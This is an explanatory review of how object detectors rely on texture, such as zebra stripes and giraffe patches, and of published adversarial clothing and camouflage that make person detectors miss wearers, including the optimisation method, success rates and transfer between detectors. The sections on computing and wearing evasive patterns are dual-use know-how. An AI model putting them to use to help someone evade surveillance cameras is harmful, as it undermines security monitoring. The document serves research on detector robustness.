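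Little work from 2025 and 2026 appears to measure how much object detectors rely on shape and texture. Much recent work instead improves the measurements for classifiers. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026), for example, distinguishes a network's preference for a cue from its dependence on that cue, and points out that a network may encode an object's shape even when texture determines its output. The same distinction would apply to a detector's class scores.

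To explain a wildlife-monitoring detector's decisions, *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) used an image generator to replace seals with plausible ice. The detector then found nothing in 36 of 44 images, and the paper concludes that the detector relied on the seals' form and not on the surroundings. But removing a seal removes both its fur and its outline, so the test doesn't show which of the two the detector needed. In some images, removing one seal raised the score of another, a small effect of context like those in the pasting experiments.

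The researchers also tried to replace the seals with boats, and 20 of the 44 attempts looked plausible. The detector still labelled half of those boats as seals. The study suggests that the detector confused the boats' textures and contours with those of seals. To tell which of the two caused the errors, the researchers would have needed a test that changed only one.

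## Why zebras and giraffes?

Two of the errors in the last section were "zebra" labels on other animals, a tiger and a half-hidden cat. Nobody seems to have counted which wrong labels detectors produce most often, and people may remember "giraffe" on a street camera more than "bench" because it makes a better story. Still, the animals' coats and COCO's list of classes give good reasons to expect that a pattern can trigger these two classes more easily than most.

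### Coats that identify a class

A texture is diagnostic of a class if it appears on almost every training example of that class and rarely on anything else. Of COCO's ten animals, only the zebra and the giraffe clearly meet both conditions. Dogs range from Dalmatians to poodles, and cats, cows, horses and birds vary too, so no single texture predicts any of these labels. Elephants, bears and sheep vary less, but their plain grey, brown or white surfaces are common on other things.

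The coat also stays visible when the animal's outline changes. A giraffe's outline is different when it lies down, bends to drink or faces away from the camera, and a photograph may cut off its neck or legs, but some of its patches remain in view.

A network can recognise a pattern from part of the body. *Automatic Detection and Recognition of Individuals in Patterned Species* (2020) used mid-level features from a pre-trained AlexNet to tell individual zebras apart by their flanks, and identified the right animal in 93.2% of test images. The features therefore capture how the stripes are arranged as well as their presence. Accuracy for tigers was 80.5%, and the researchers suspect that such features suit stripes better than a jaguar's spots.

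The case that detectors rely on texture is somewhat stronger for zebras than for giraffes. COCO also has the class "horse", and a horse has nearly the same outline as a zebra, so the coat is the easiest way to tell them apart. No other COCO class has a giraffe's neck and legs, so a detector could learn to recognise giraffes by shape alone.

### The leopard-print sofa

Khurshudov (2015), in *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears*, gave an early example of a diagnostic coat pattern misleading an image classifier. He ran a photograph of a leopard-print sofa through CaffeNet, a CNN similar to AlexNet, which assigned it to class 290, "jaguar" in the usual ImageNet numbering. He reported that commercial services from Clarifai, Wolfram, Microsoft and Google did no better, though he had turned the sofa by 90 degrees in at least one of these tests.

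His explanation is that a leopard can take many poses, each with a different outline, while its spots are visible in all of them. A CNN can therefore recognize leopards well by matching small spotted patches across the whole image. ImageNet also has separate classes for leopards, jaguars and cheetahs, which differ more clearly in their spots than in their build. Jaguars have large rings of spots with a dot inside, leopards have smaller rings, and cheetahs have plain spots. Leopard-print sofas are so rare in the training photographs that ignoring them barely reduces a network's accuracy.

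This demonstration used one picture, and the print covered the whole sofa, whereas a jumper leaves a person's head and legs uncovered. Khurshudov also claims that CNNs learn nothing about an object's structure, which is too strong given the later experiments on shape. But his account of why spots are so useful in training applies equally well to stripes and patches.

### What the list of classes leaves out

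*Background-Foreground Segmentation for Interior Sensing in Automotive Industry* (2021) reproduces COCO's list of classes, which does not include tigers, leopards, cheetahs, or clothes such as jumpers and shirts. Stripes can therefore raise the score for "zebra" without also raising a score for "tiger" or "striped shirt" that might exceed it.

A longer list of classes makes a visible difference. In *Explorations in Texture Learning*, Hoak and McDaniel (2024) ran a ResNet-50 with ImageNet's 1,000 classes on texture photographs and recorded its top prediction for each. The photographs came from a collection of 5,640 web images sorted under 47 words such as "striped" and "bubbly", an average of 120 per word.

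| Texture word | Most frequent labels |
|---|---|
| Striped | Zebra 38.1%, tiger 16.9%, velvet 9.3% |
| Knitted | Dishrag 33.1%, wool 23.9%, cardigan 18.8% |
| Polka-dotted | Bib 24.7%, Windsor tie 12.5%, wallet 8.9% |
| Blotchy | Velvet 16.4%, ant 5.8%, fig 3.2% |
| Lined | Shower curtain 14.2%, web site 9.4%, window shade 7.3% |
| Banded | Shower curtain 14.2%, bib 7.9%, Windsor tie 7.9% |

The classifier gave 76% of the knitted images one of three textile labels, none of which are in COCO. Of the labels in the "striped" row, COCO has only "zebra". But a detector can report nothing, which this classifier could not, so it need not report a zebra every time the classifier would have chosen a label that COCO lacks.

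The deeper ResNet-152 labelled 42.6% of the striped images "zebra". The link is fairly specific, since "zebra" is not among either network's top three labels for lined or banded images. Some associations come from accidents of the training data. Hoak and McDaniel, for example, easily found several polka-dotted bibs among ImageNet's photographs of bibs. Other expected associations are missing. The ResNet-50 most often labelled scaly images "honeycomb", and its top three labels for them included no fish or reptile.

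Some of the striped pictures behind the zebra figure may well show real zebras or tigers, in which case the classifier was right. *Describing Textures in the Wild* (2013), which introduced the collection, describes its pictures as textures found on the web that fill the image. The test also can't be repeated for giraffe patches with this classifier, because ImageNet's 1,000 classes do not include the giraffe.

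### Why stripes can mean "zebra" in training and "shirt" on a street

How strongly a pattern indicates a class depends on what else carries it. In an invented example, 1% of the objects in a training set are zebras, and bold black-and-white stripes cover 95% of the zebras and 0.2% of the other objects. Among 100,000 objects there are 1,000 zebras, 950 of them with visible stripes, and 99,000 other objects, 198 of them striped. The probability that a striped object is a zebra is

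$$P(\text{zebra} \mid \text{stripes}) = \frac{950}{950 + 198} \approx 0.83$$

This is Bayes' theorem in whole numbers. Now suppose that on a city street one object in a million is a zebra, and that 2% of the others have such stripes, mostly on clothes. Among a billion objects there are 1,000 zebras, again 950 of them striped, and about 20 million other striped things:

$$P(\text{zebra} \mid \text{stripes}) \approx \frac{950}{950 + 20{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00005$$

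The probability is now about 0.005%, mostly because zebras are rarer. If zebras still made up 1% of objects and the only change were that the share of other objects with stripes rose to 2%, the probability would be 32%.

In the training set, stripes appear on 95% of zebras and 0.2% of other objects, so they are 475 times as common on zebras. For an idealised detector with sigmoid scores, finding stripes therefore adds the logarithm of 475, about 6.2, to the raw score for "zebra". Without other evidence, the raw score starts at −4.6, the logarithm of 1/99, so stripes raise it to about 1.6, which gives a final score of 0.83. On the street, the raw score should start at −13.8 and stripes should add 3.9, but the detector still computes 0.83 because its weights do not change after training.

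Real detectors combine many features and do not apply Bayes' theorem explicitly. The example also treats stripes as the only evidence, which makes the error look more likely than it is. COCO does, however, give a network many examples from which to learn such associations. Lin and colleagues reported more than 5,000 labelled instances for 82 of their 91 categories.

### Testing the link between stripes and "zebra"

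*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a method for measuring whether a concept such as "striped" affects a network's score for a class, without retraining the network. A researcher runs pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the network, records the values of all units in one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of values. The vector $v$, at right angles to the classifier's boundary, gives the direction in which the layer's values change as an image becomes "more striped".

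For each photograph of a zebra, the method computes how the raw zebra score $h$ would change after a small step in that direction:

$$S = \nabla h \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S$ is positive. If a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score in 90 of 100 photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9.

Any set of pictures yields a direction, which may be meaningless, so the researchers repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures and kept only concepts whose scores differed consistently from 0.5. They applied the method to two ImageNet classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3, and compared "striped" with "dotted" and "zigzagged". In one layer, "dotted" also had a high score for zebras, but it failed the significance test. In every result that passed, "striped" was the most important of the three concepts.

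To check the method, they trained networks on pictures with the class name written into the image, so a network could learn the picture, the word or both. They then measured accuracy on pictures without words to see which a network was using, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. *FastCAV* (2025), which computes the directions more quickly, again found that "striped" influences the class "zebra".

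The score measures only how often stripes help, so a concept that raised the zebra score by a tiny amount in every photograph would get a perfect 1. The comparison also covered only other patterns, so it can't show whether stripes matter more than a zebra's head or legs. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that concept directions can differ in their effect between layers, depend on position in the image and become entangled with other concepts. The "striped" direction might partly represent strong contrast, for instance.

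Patterns other than stripes can also produce the label "zebra", even if they don't resemble the animal. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues altered an image of what was essentially random noise until the network labelled it "zebra" with 100% confidence. The adversarial image's TCAV scores differed from those of real zebras.

### Units that respond to textures

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, studied single units instead of directions across a whole layer. They collected images with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, including the 47 texture words that Hoak and McDaniel later used. For each unit, they marked the places where its value was in the top 0.5% and measured the IoU between those places and the areas labelled with each concept. They called the unit a detector for the concept with the highest IoU if that IoU exceeded 0.04.

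In AlexNet, colours and textures dominated the first two layers, while more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the fifth and last convolutional layer. Texture information is therefore available early, and later layers can combine it with other evidence. Islam and colleagues compared Network Dissection with their own method of counting texture units. Both counts were lower in networks with larger receptive fields, except that Network Dissection's count was unexpectedly low for the BagNet with 9-pixel squares.

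It can be hard to tell whether a unit responds to a pattern or an object. The method matched one unit to "crosswalk", while human annotators had described it as responding to horizontal lines. For another unit, the annotators wrote "windows" and the method chose the texture "chequered". A unit that responds to both a pedestrian crossing and a striped shirt does no harm as long as later layers also use other features.

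But the threshold of 0.04 is low, and a match doesn't show that a unit affects the output. Bau and colleagues also used a random rotation to mix the values of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, although the rotated layer held the same information and could support the same accuracy. Counting texture units is therefore a poor way to measure how much a network depends on texture.

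### Textures in ordinary photographs

The photographs in Hoak and McDaniel's first study showed little besides texture. In a follow-up, *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024), Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel turned to photographs of objects. They first ran 362,880 synthetic images of 56 textures through ImageNet classifiers and calculated how strongly each texture was associated with each class. They then assigned a texture to every photograph in ImageNet's validation set and found the most common one for each class. Classifiers were up to 67% more accurate on photographs with their class's most common texture than on the rest.

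Hoak and colleagues also examined ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unedited photographs that classifiers confidently mislabel. More than 90% had a texture other than the usual one for their true class. The researchers conclude that texture bias explains these errors.

The way they identified textures weakens that conclusion. They compared the classifier's output for each photograph with its typical output for each texture and chose the closest match, without analysing the surface in the photograph. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a dragonfly "honeycomb" because of the shape of its wings. Its output then resembles that for honeycombed textures, so the method assigns the texture "honeycombed" and counts the mistake as a texture error. The method therefore produces some of the reported agreement between textures and wrong labels.

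As a partial check, ten graduate students chose among four textures for each photograph. They picked the same one as the method in 61% of cases, against 25% expected by chance. Agreement was above 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed". The study leaves object detectors to future work.

### Does a distinctive coat make an animal easy to detect?

Older results on other datasets do not clearly show that detectors find zebras unusually well, as they should if the coat were all that mattered. Girshick and colleagues reported that R-CNN had an average precision of 49.6 for zebras on the 200-class detection benchmark of the 2013 ImageNet challenge. That was better than for people (41.7) and hippopotamuses (38.0) but worse than for antelopes (53.8) and armadillos (54.0).

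*Deep Learning Object Detection Methods for Ecological Camera Trap Data* (2018) reports an accuracy of 90.0% for giraffes and 61.7% for zebras, even though there were fewer images of giraffes (87) than of zebras (767). The margin of error is about 13 percentage points for giraffes and 11 for zebras. Group size alone doesn't explain the low accuracy for zebras. Overlapping animals are harder to separate, and there were almost five zebras per image against 1.4 giraffes, but wildebeest came in groups of seven and had an accuracy of 89.1%.

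Such scores don't measure how easily a print triggers a label. A detector can miss many real zebras in a dense herd and still label a few bold stripes on a coat as a zebra.

### Why don't striped shirts turn people into zebras?

Stripes can be strong evidence for "zebra" even though striped shirts are common and detectors usually label the people wearing them correctly, because other evidence, such as a face, can outweigh the stripes. In the Bayes example, suppose a human face is visible in half of the 198 striped objects that aren't zebras, many of which are people, and in one in a thousand of the boxes around striped zebras. Among striped objects with a face, there are then about 99 others for every zebra, so the face lowers the probability of "zebra" from 83% to about 1%.

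A region that covers only the shirt contains no face to counteract the stripes, so the detector can still draw an extra zebra box on the chest, as in the earlier example of the patched jumper. If a test only checks whether the person was found, people in striped shirts can count as "detected correctly" despite these extra boxes.

Training probably helps as well. Some of the many people labelled in COCO must be wearing stripes, so the network learns from their boxes that thin, straight, even stripes occur on people. A zebra's stripes vary in width, fork and curve around the body, so a network can learn to tell them from stripes on clothing. The lined and banded images that the ResNet-50 labelled as curtains and ties suggest that classifiers learn such differences to some extent.

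Giraffe print is much less common on clothes than stripes, so the training photographs probably contain few people wearing it, whose presence would weaken the link between brown patches and "giraffe". Good results with striped shirts are therefore only weak evidence that a detector will handle a giraffe-print jumper correctly.

### Ordinary animal prints

No published study seems to have tested object detectors on people wearing ordinary zebra or giraffe prints and counted the labels the detectors assigned. Commercial knitwear designed to make detectors report animals uses computed patterns instead of ordinary prints.

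The closest evidence comes from control groups in studies of adversarial clothing. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023) compared a computed pattern with random ones on simulated people, using Faster R-CNN. Random colours hid the person in less than 0.2% of cases, and random patterns of the same type as the computed one in about 1%. The computed pattern hid the person in 95% to 99.5% of cases, depending on how much a box had to overlap the person to count as a detection. So an unusual print alone almost never made this detector miss someone.

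None of these random patterns imitated an animal's coat, and the test counted only missed people, so a box labelled "giraffe" next to a correct person box would not have changed the result. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) also used ordinary and random-pattern clothes as controls, in videos of five volunteers, but it too measured whether the clothing evaded detection. How often a shop-bought giraffe print produces a giraffe box therefore remains unknown.

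## How do patterns computed to fool a detector work, and how often do they succeed?

An adversarial pattern comes from a calculation that uses a detector to find the colours that most reduce its score for a person. An ordinary print, which isn't made this way, can look just as odd to an onlooker, but the two patterns' effects on detectors differ greatly.

### What the calculation minimises

To compute an adversarial pattern, researchers keep the trained detector's weights fixed and change the pattern's pixels. For each pixel, the gradient shows how much the person score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. A program shifts every pixel in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats this many times.

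As an invented example, suppose a pattern covers 10,000 pixels and a small change to any one of them moves the raw person score up or down by 0.001. If every change lowers the score, the raw score falls by 10, from 3 to −7, and the sigmoid score drops from 0.95 to 0.001. If the changes are random, most of their effects cancel, so the raw score typically moves by only about 0.1 (0.001 × √10,000) and the sigmoid score stays at about 0.95. In a real network the effect of one pixel depends on the others, but this cancelling helps explain why random patterns have so little effect.

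A pattern that works in one photograph may fail when the wearer turns or walks away. Researchers therefore minimise the average person score over many photographs and simulated views:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[f\big(x,\,t(\delta)\big)\big]$$

Here $\delta$ is the pattern, $x$ is a photograph of a person, and $t$ is a random change in the pattern's appearance, such as a different size, tilt or brightness. The function $f$ is the detector's person score with the changed pattern on the person, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over photographs and changes. Suppose one pattern gives a score of 0.1 from the front and 0.9 from the side, and another gives 0.4 from both. The averages are 0.5 and 0.4, so minimizing the average selects the second pattern. At a threshold of 0.5, that pattern hides the wearer from both directions.

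### Which score to lower

Many detectors compute more than one score that could serve as $f$. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, compared three choices of $f$ for YOLOv2, which has separate objectness and class scores. They computed square patterns about 40 centimetres wide, designed for a person to hold on cardboard, and pasted them onto people in pedestrian photographs. The table gives the share of people that YOLOv2 still found, out of those it had found without a pattern.

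| Pattern | People still found |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 87.1% |
| Computed to lower the class score for "person" | 77.6% |
| Computed to lower objectness times class score | 39.3% |
| Computed to lower objectness | 26.5% |

Lowering only the class score worked little better than random noise, and Thys and colleagues found that it tended to replace "person" with another COCO class. One pattern, computed to lower the product of the two scores, resembled a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 labelled it as one. The calculation did not target that class, but adding evidence for another class was an effective way to weaken "person". Of the results in these studies, this is the closest to a person in a jumper being labelled a giraffe.

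Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding a printed pattern. They write that it seemed to work quite well if held in the right position, but they did not count successes.

### Stop signs

Two years earlier, it was unclear whether any printed pattern could fool a detector. Evtimov and colleagues had altered stop signs with posters and stickers, and two road-sign classifiers mislabelled them. Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the same images and videos of these signs in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as unaltered ones.

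Lu and colleagues attributed this to how the classifiers received their images. The earlier study had cropped each picture to the sign and resized it, which probably removed most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to find its own boxes, which are rarely exact, so a pattern has to work at many positions within a box. The classifiers also took images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so an attacker had few pixels to overcome. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

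Their test used signs that Evtimov and colleagues had computed to fool classifiers, and a pattern computed for one model often fails on another. The test therefore did not show what a pattern computed for a detector could do.

*ShapeShifter* (2018) fooled an off-the-shelf Faster R-CNN with stop signs that carried plainly visible computed patterns. It also shows COCO photographs of real stop signs that the detector got wrong, with graffiti, stickers or foreign words that nobody had designed to fool it. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) describes computed posters and stickers that make a detector miss a stop sign, and inconspicuous stickers that make it report a stop sign where there is none.

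A stop sign is flat, rigid and always the same shape, and a poster can cover all of it. People vary much more, their clothes fold, and a garment leaves the face and hands uncovered.

### From cardboard to clothes

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, accounted for the way cloth folds when computing their pattern. They filmed people walking in T-shirts with a chequerboard print, measured how the squares shifted and stretched, and included these distortions among the changes $t$. In digital tests, which insert the pattern into existing video frames, its success rate was 74% against YOLOv2 and 61% against Faster R-CNN. The rates were 48% and 34% for a pattern computed without the measured distortions.

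They then printed the patterns on white T-shirts and filmed two or three people walking, one of them in the adversarial shirt. A frame counted as a success if the detector missed the wearer but still found a person in normal clothes, which excludes frames in which the detector found no one. The shirt fooled YOLOv2 in 57% of frames and Faster R-CNN in 47%. A T-shirt printed with the pattern from Thys and colleagues' method fooled YOLOv2 in only 18%.

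Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, photographed a person in several printed sweatshirts in ten places, from the front and back and at two distances. They counted a full success if the detector drew no box on the wearer, and a partial success if a box covered less than half of the person. Sweatshirts with patterns computed for YOLOv2 succeeded about half the time against that detector.

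A single pattern on the chest disappears from view when the wearer turns. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, computed a repeating texture so that any large enough piece should work, and had a tailor make T-shirts, skirts and dresses from the printed cloth. Three people turned in a circle two metres from a camera, indoors and outdoors, giving 192 test frames per garment. Against YOLOv2, the dress had a mean success rate of 89%, the T-shirt 77% and the skirt 29%, so the visible area of the texture seems to matter a great deal. *Area is all you need* (2023) similarly found that the total area of patches affected success more than an arrangement optimised for size did.

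The 2022 texture is garish. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023) computed only patterns that look like military camouflage and simulated the clothes on three-dimensional bodies. The researchers made T-shirts and trousers with the resulting patterns and tested them on three people.

The table lists the results with worn clothes. The controls are clothes with random colours or random camouflage.

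| Clothing | Detector | What counted as success | Success | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirt (Xu and colleagues) | YOLOv2 | Wearer missed, other person found | 57% | – |
| T-shirt (Xu and colleagues) | Faster R-CNN | As above | 47% | – |
| Sweatshirt (Wu and colleagues) | YOLOv2 | No box on the wearer | about 50% | – |
| All-over texture (Hu and colleagues) | YOLOv2 | No person box with IoU above 0.5 | 74% | 9% |
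| All-over texture (Hu and colleagues) | Faster R-CNN | As above | 93% | 0% |
| Computed camouflage (2023) | Faster R-CNN | No person box with IoU above 0.1 | 86% | 0% |

### What counts as hiding a person

The studies count success differently, so the rise from about 50% to about 90% is not a clean measure of progress. The 2023 study tested the 2022 texture against Faster R-CNN on simulated people, varying how much a person box had to overlap the figure to count as a detection. The texture's success rate was 99.98% when the required overlap (IoU) was 0.5, 87% at 0.3, 22% at 0.1 and 1.4% at 0.01. The detector had nearly always drawn a box labelled "person" somewhere on the figure, but the box fitted badly.

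Someone watching a screen can still tell from a badly fitting person box that a person is there. The worn texture's 93% success rate was measured with a required IoU of 0.5, so it may include many frames with such a box. The computed camouflage had a 95% success rate even with a required IoU of 0.01, which makes its 86% with real clothes stronger evidence that a pattern can hide a person from Faster R-CNN.

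The score threshold matters in the same way. Xu and colleagues used 0.7, so a pattern that reduced a person's score from 0.95 to 0.6 counted as a success. At a threshold of 0.25, the default in Ultralytics' software, the detector would still have drawn a box around the person. Hu and colleagues avoided choosing a single threshold by averaging the success rate over nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. A person whose only box scores 0.45 is hidden at five of the nine, which counts as 0.56 of a success.

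Covering part of a person can reduce detection even without a computed pattern. When Wu and colleagues pasted a plain grey rectangle over people's bodies, the average precision of one Faster R-CNN fell from 82.2 to 50.0. A pattern computed for YOLOv2 lowered it to 21.5, so about half of the total drop came from hiding the torso. A worn print doesn't hide the torso in the same way, because the wearer's outline remains intact.

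### Results from 2026

*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes camouflage built from small tiles, with both the tiles and their arrangement computed. The paper reports an average success rate of 86.2% across detectors but does not break that average down. The ten detectors tested include recent versions of YOLO, Faster R-CNN and two transformers of the DETR family. Most of the tests were digital, with a simulated person in street scenes under sun, rain, dusk and night. Against YOLOv5, the pattern's success rate was 97.5%, compared with 73.6% for the 2023 camouflage and 12.8% for random camouflage.

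Wang and colleagues also made real clothes. Their graph shows that the clothes had a success rate above 90% at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. The 86.2% figure does not measure the chance that someone in such clothes would escape detection by an unknown camera.

*VFACamou* (2026), another all-over camouflage, reports success rates from 40.3% against YOLOv3 to 95.6% against Mask R-CNN. In the same comparison, a method with the same name as Hu and colleagues' 2022 texture reaches 12.1% against Faster R-CNN, compared with 93% in Hu and colleagues' own test. The garments, scenes and detector versions differ, so one study's figure doesn't reliably predict how well the same method will work elsewhere.

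Computed patterns can also fool detectors that use thermal cameras. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) tested clothing with computed patterns against YOLOv9 and reports a success rate of 80.1% indoors and 76.9% outdoors. The rates were 7.1% and 8.4% for ordinary clothes, and 26.5% and 23.0% for clothes with a random pattern. Random patterns, which were not optimised against the detector, therefore hid people far more often in thermal images than the random patterns tested in visible light did.

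### Why success falls with distance, angle, folds and light

Printing a pattern on cloth usually makes it less effective. The success rate of Xu and colleagues' T-shirts fell by 17 percentage points against YOLOv2 and 14 against Faster R-CNN. The 2023 camouflage's success rate fell from 99.4% on simulated people to 85.9% on real ones. A version computed without simulating how clothes deform reached only 19.3% when worn.

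A pattern loses detail in the image as its wearer gets farther from the camera. If a person 170 centimetres tall is 340 pixels high at 3 metres, one centimetre of cloth covers 2 pixels. At 9 metres the person is about 113 pixels high and one centimetre covers 0.67 of a pixel, so the camera blends neighbouring details into an average colour. In the digital tests of *AdvTiles*, the computed pattern's success rate fell from 95.9% at 3 metres to 60.8% at 9. The rate for random camouflage rose from 16.8% to 32.2%, because the detector missed more people in general at the longer distance. The computed pattern's advantage over a random one therefore shrank from 79 percentage points to 29, a larger drop than in its own success rate.

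Xu and colleagues' T-shirts succeeded much less often once the wearer had turned by 30 degrees. A flat print seen at that angle keeps 87% of its apparent width, so narrowing alone explains little of the drop. On a rounded body, turning also moves part of the print out of sight, and the rest is seen at many different angles. Hu and colleagues' all-over texture worked almost every time from the front and back but less well from the side, where less cloth is visible. Posture also mattered. Xu and colleagues' shirt succeeded in 63% of frames when the wearer was running in place but in only 32% when the wearer was sitting.

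Folds bring distant parts of a pattern together and hide others. Studies disagree on whether simulating them helps. In Xu and colleagues' tests with worn shirts, simulating folds raised success against YOLOv2 from 37% to 57%. Wu and colleagues found that it made their patterns worse, and suspect that the extra distortions made the calculation harder. The results may differ because Xu and colleagues used distortions measured on moving people, while Wu and colleagues used random ones.

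Light and printing change the pattern's colours. Xu and colleagues report that their shirt had a success rate against YOLOv2 of 64% indoors and 47% outdoors, and they attribute the difference to conditions such as changing light. Hu and colleagues found little difference between indoor and outdoor scenes, though their subjects stayed two metres from the camera in both.

To separate these causes, Wu and colleagues made paper dolls by laying small printed patterns on printed photographs of people, then photographed them. The dolls had no real folds and the prints were accurate, but the patterns worked only slightly better than on full-size posters. The researchers conclude that most of the loss comes from the camera's pixels, automatic corrections and compression.

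### Patterns tested on a different detector

All the results for worn patterns in the table come from tests on the detector the researchers had computed the pattern to fool. Someone walking past a shop's camera usually doesn't know which detector it uses, so success on other detectors, known as transfer, matters more in practice.

In Xu and colleagues' digital tests, patterns computed for YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN fooled the other detector in only 10% to 13% of frames. Their weaker patterns and the one from Thys and colleagues' method had nearly the same success rates, so the detectors may have missed people almost as often without any of these patterns. *Area is all you need* reports that patterns transfer poorly between versions of one architecture and not at all between different architectures.

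Other studies found much more transfer between detectors. The camouflage computed for Faster R-CNN in 2023 had a success rate of 92% against Mask R-CNN, 65% against Deformable DETR and 23% against YOLOv3. A pattern that Wang and colleagues computed for YOLOv8 had a success rate of 76% against YOLOv5, 63% against YOLO26 and 97% against FCOS, a one-stage detector without anchors. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) claims strong transfer among YOLO versions and in both directions between YOLO and Faster R-CNN.

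A pattern seems more likely to fool a detector similar in design to the one it was computed against, as with Cao and Johnson's artificial images. The 2023 camouflage had its highest success rate against a close relative of Faster R-CNN. But its rate against FCOS was also high, so similar design is not the whole explanation.

The largest comparison is *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024). It computed 280 patches, tested them on 28 real-time detectors and measured how much the detectors' mean average precision fell. Patches computed on larger models transferred better, and those computed on the larger versions of YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 transferred best. YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 were also the most robust detectors. The tests were digital, on pedestrian photographs and COCO images, so they don't show how often patches printed on clothes succeed.

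A pattern designed to fool one detector may also fool others in digital tests but not when worn. Wu and colleagues' patterns for YOLOv2 greatly reduced the precision of several Faster R-CNN detectors in edited photographs, but they transferred poorly to other detectors on sweatshirts. Folds and the camera weaken a pattern's effect, so a pattern that barely fools another detector in digital tests can fail when worn.

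Researchers can also compute one pattern to fool several detectors. Xu and colleagues did this by giving more weight to whichever detector the pattern fooled less. In digital tests, the pattern succeeded 53% of the time against YOLOv2 and 47% against Faster R-CNN. Patterns made for each detector alone did better, at 74% and 61% respectively. These results don't show that a combined pattern would work on a detector left out of the calculation.

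### Do these patterns work as textures?

Hu and colleagues designed a cloth texture so that any large enough piece of it would fool a detector, and tested this in edited photographs. Thys and colleagues' pattern reduced YOLOv2's average precision to 0.35 when whole. When Hu and colleagues repeated that pattern side by side and cut out random pieces, average precision stayed at 0.83. Random pieces of their own texture reduced it to 0.36, so the texture, unlike Thys and colleagues' pattern, does not depend on its layout.

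But a general resemblance between textures is not enough to fool a detector. When Wu and colleagues held one of their posters upside down, it performed poorly, even though turning a pattern by 180 degrees preserves its colours, its contrast, and the spacing and slope of its lines. A piece of a Georges Seurat painting that looks similar to their best pattern wasn't consistently better than plain grey. The 2023 camouflage worked far better than random camouflage, although it looked much like ordinary clothing to human raters. On a scale from 1 to 7, 93 people rated its naturalness 4.9 on average, compared with 5.1 and 6.1 for two common clothing patterns.

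These results are a reason not to attribute every failure to texture bias. A detector that mistakes any brown patches for a giraffe should also mistake a slightly different arrangement of them. But the computed patterns depend on details that a person would hardly notice or not think important.

Most computed patterns also have a different effect from an animal print, since they are computed to lower the detector's score for "person" or for any object. Wu and colleagues computed a pattern to hide people and pasted it onto other things. For cows, average precision fell from 83.3 to 2.4, while a grey patch reduced it only to 28.6. Precision fell similarly for most of the 20 classes tested, and the researchers suggest this may be because people appear in photographs alongside most of them. A pattern that suppresses objects in general doesn't need to resemble any other object, so its success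 is weak evidence that an animal print would produce an animal label.

The same kind of calculation can instead raise the score of a chosen class, as with the stickers that produced false stop signs. Commercial knitwear meant to trigger animal labels is closer to this case, and the next section covers tests of it.

### Patterns that people can't interpret

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that small details can have such large effects because photographs contain "non-robust features". These patterns predict the label well, but people can't interpret them, and a small change can destroy or reverse them. Training a network only to predict labels doesn't penalize it for relying on them.

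In one experiment, researchers changed photographs very slightly until a classifier gave them a different label, then trained a new network on the changed photographs with those labels. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". The labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network still classified ordinary photographs with good accuracy. The slight changes must therefore have contained real information about cats, even though nobody could see it.

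If detectors learn such features too, a computed pattern could lower the person score without using anything people would call stripes, patches or shape. But the findings may not apply to an adversarial jumper, because Ilyas and colleagues studied classifiers rather than detectors, and their changes were too small to notice, while a jumper visibly changes thousands of pixels.

Later papers dispute what these features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. On that view, they are closer to the local shapes that Burgert and colleagues found classifiers depend on. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful in general, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

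*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial images don't use such features, but instead exploit "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights. A pattern that relies on such a bug, rather than on a feature of the data, should stop working when the same design is trained again. Wu and colleagues retrained several of their detectors, and all the patterns computed for the original versions still worked well in digital tests. Those patterns probably didn't depend on accidents of one training run, although poor transfer between some designs suggests that the architecture also affects which features a detector uses.

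*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples at least partly to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share dimensions. Three features in two dimensions, for example, can be stored as directions 120 degrees apart. Adding 2 units of one feature then lowers the reading of each of the others by 1, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. A pattern could therefore reduce the evidence for "person" by activating an unrelated feature. The paper's direct tests used small artificial networks. The researchers could not change superposition directly in real networks, so they could not measure how much it contributes there.

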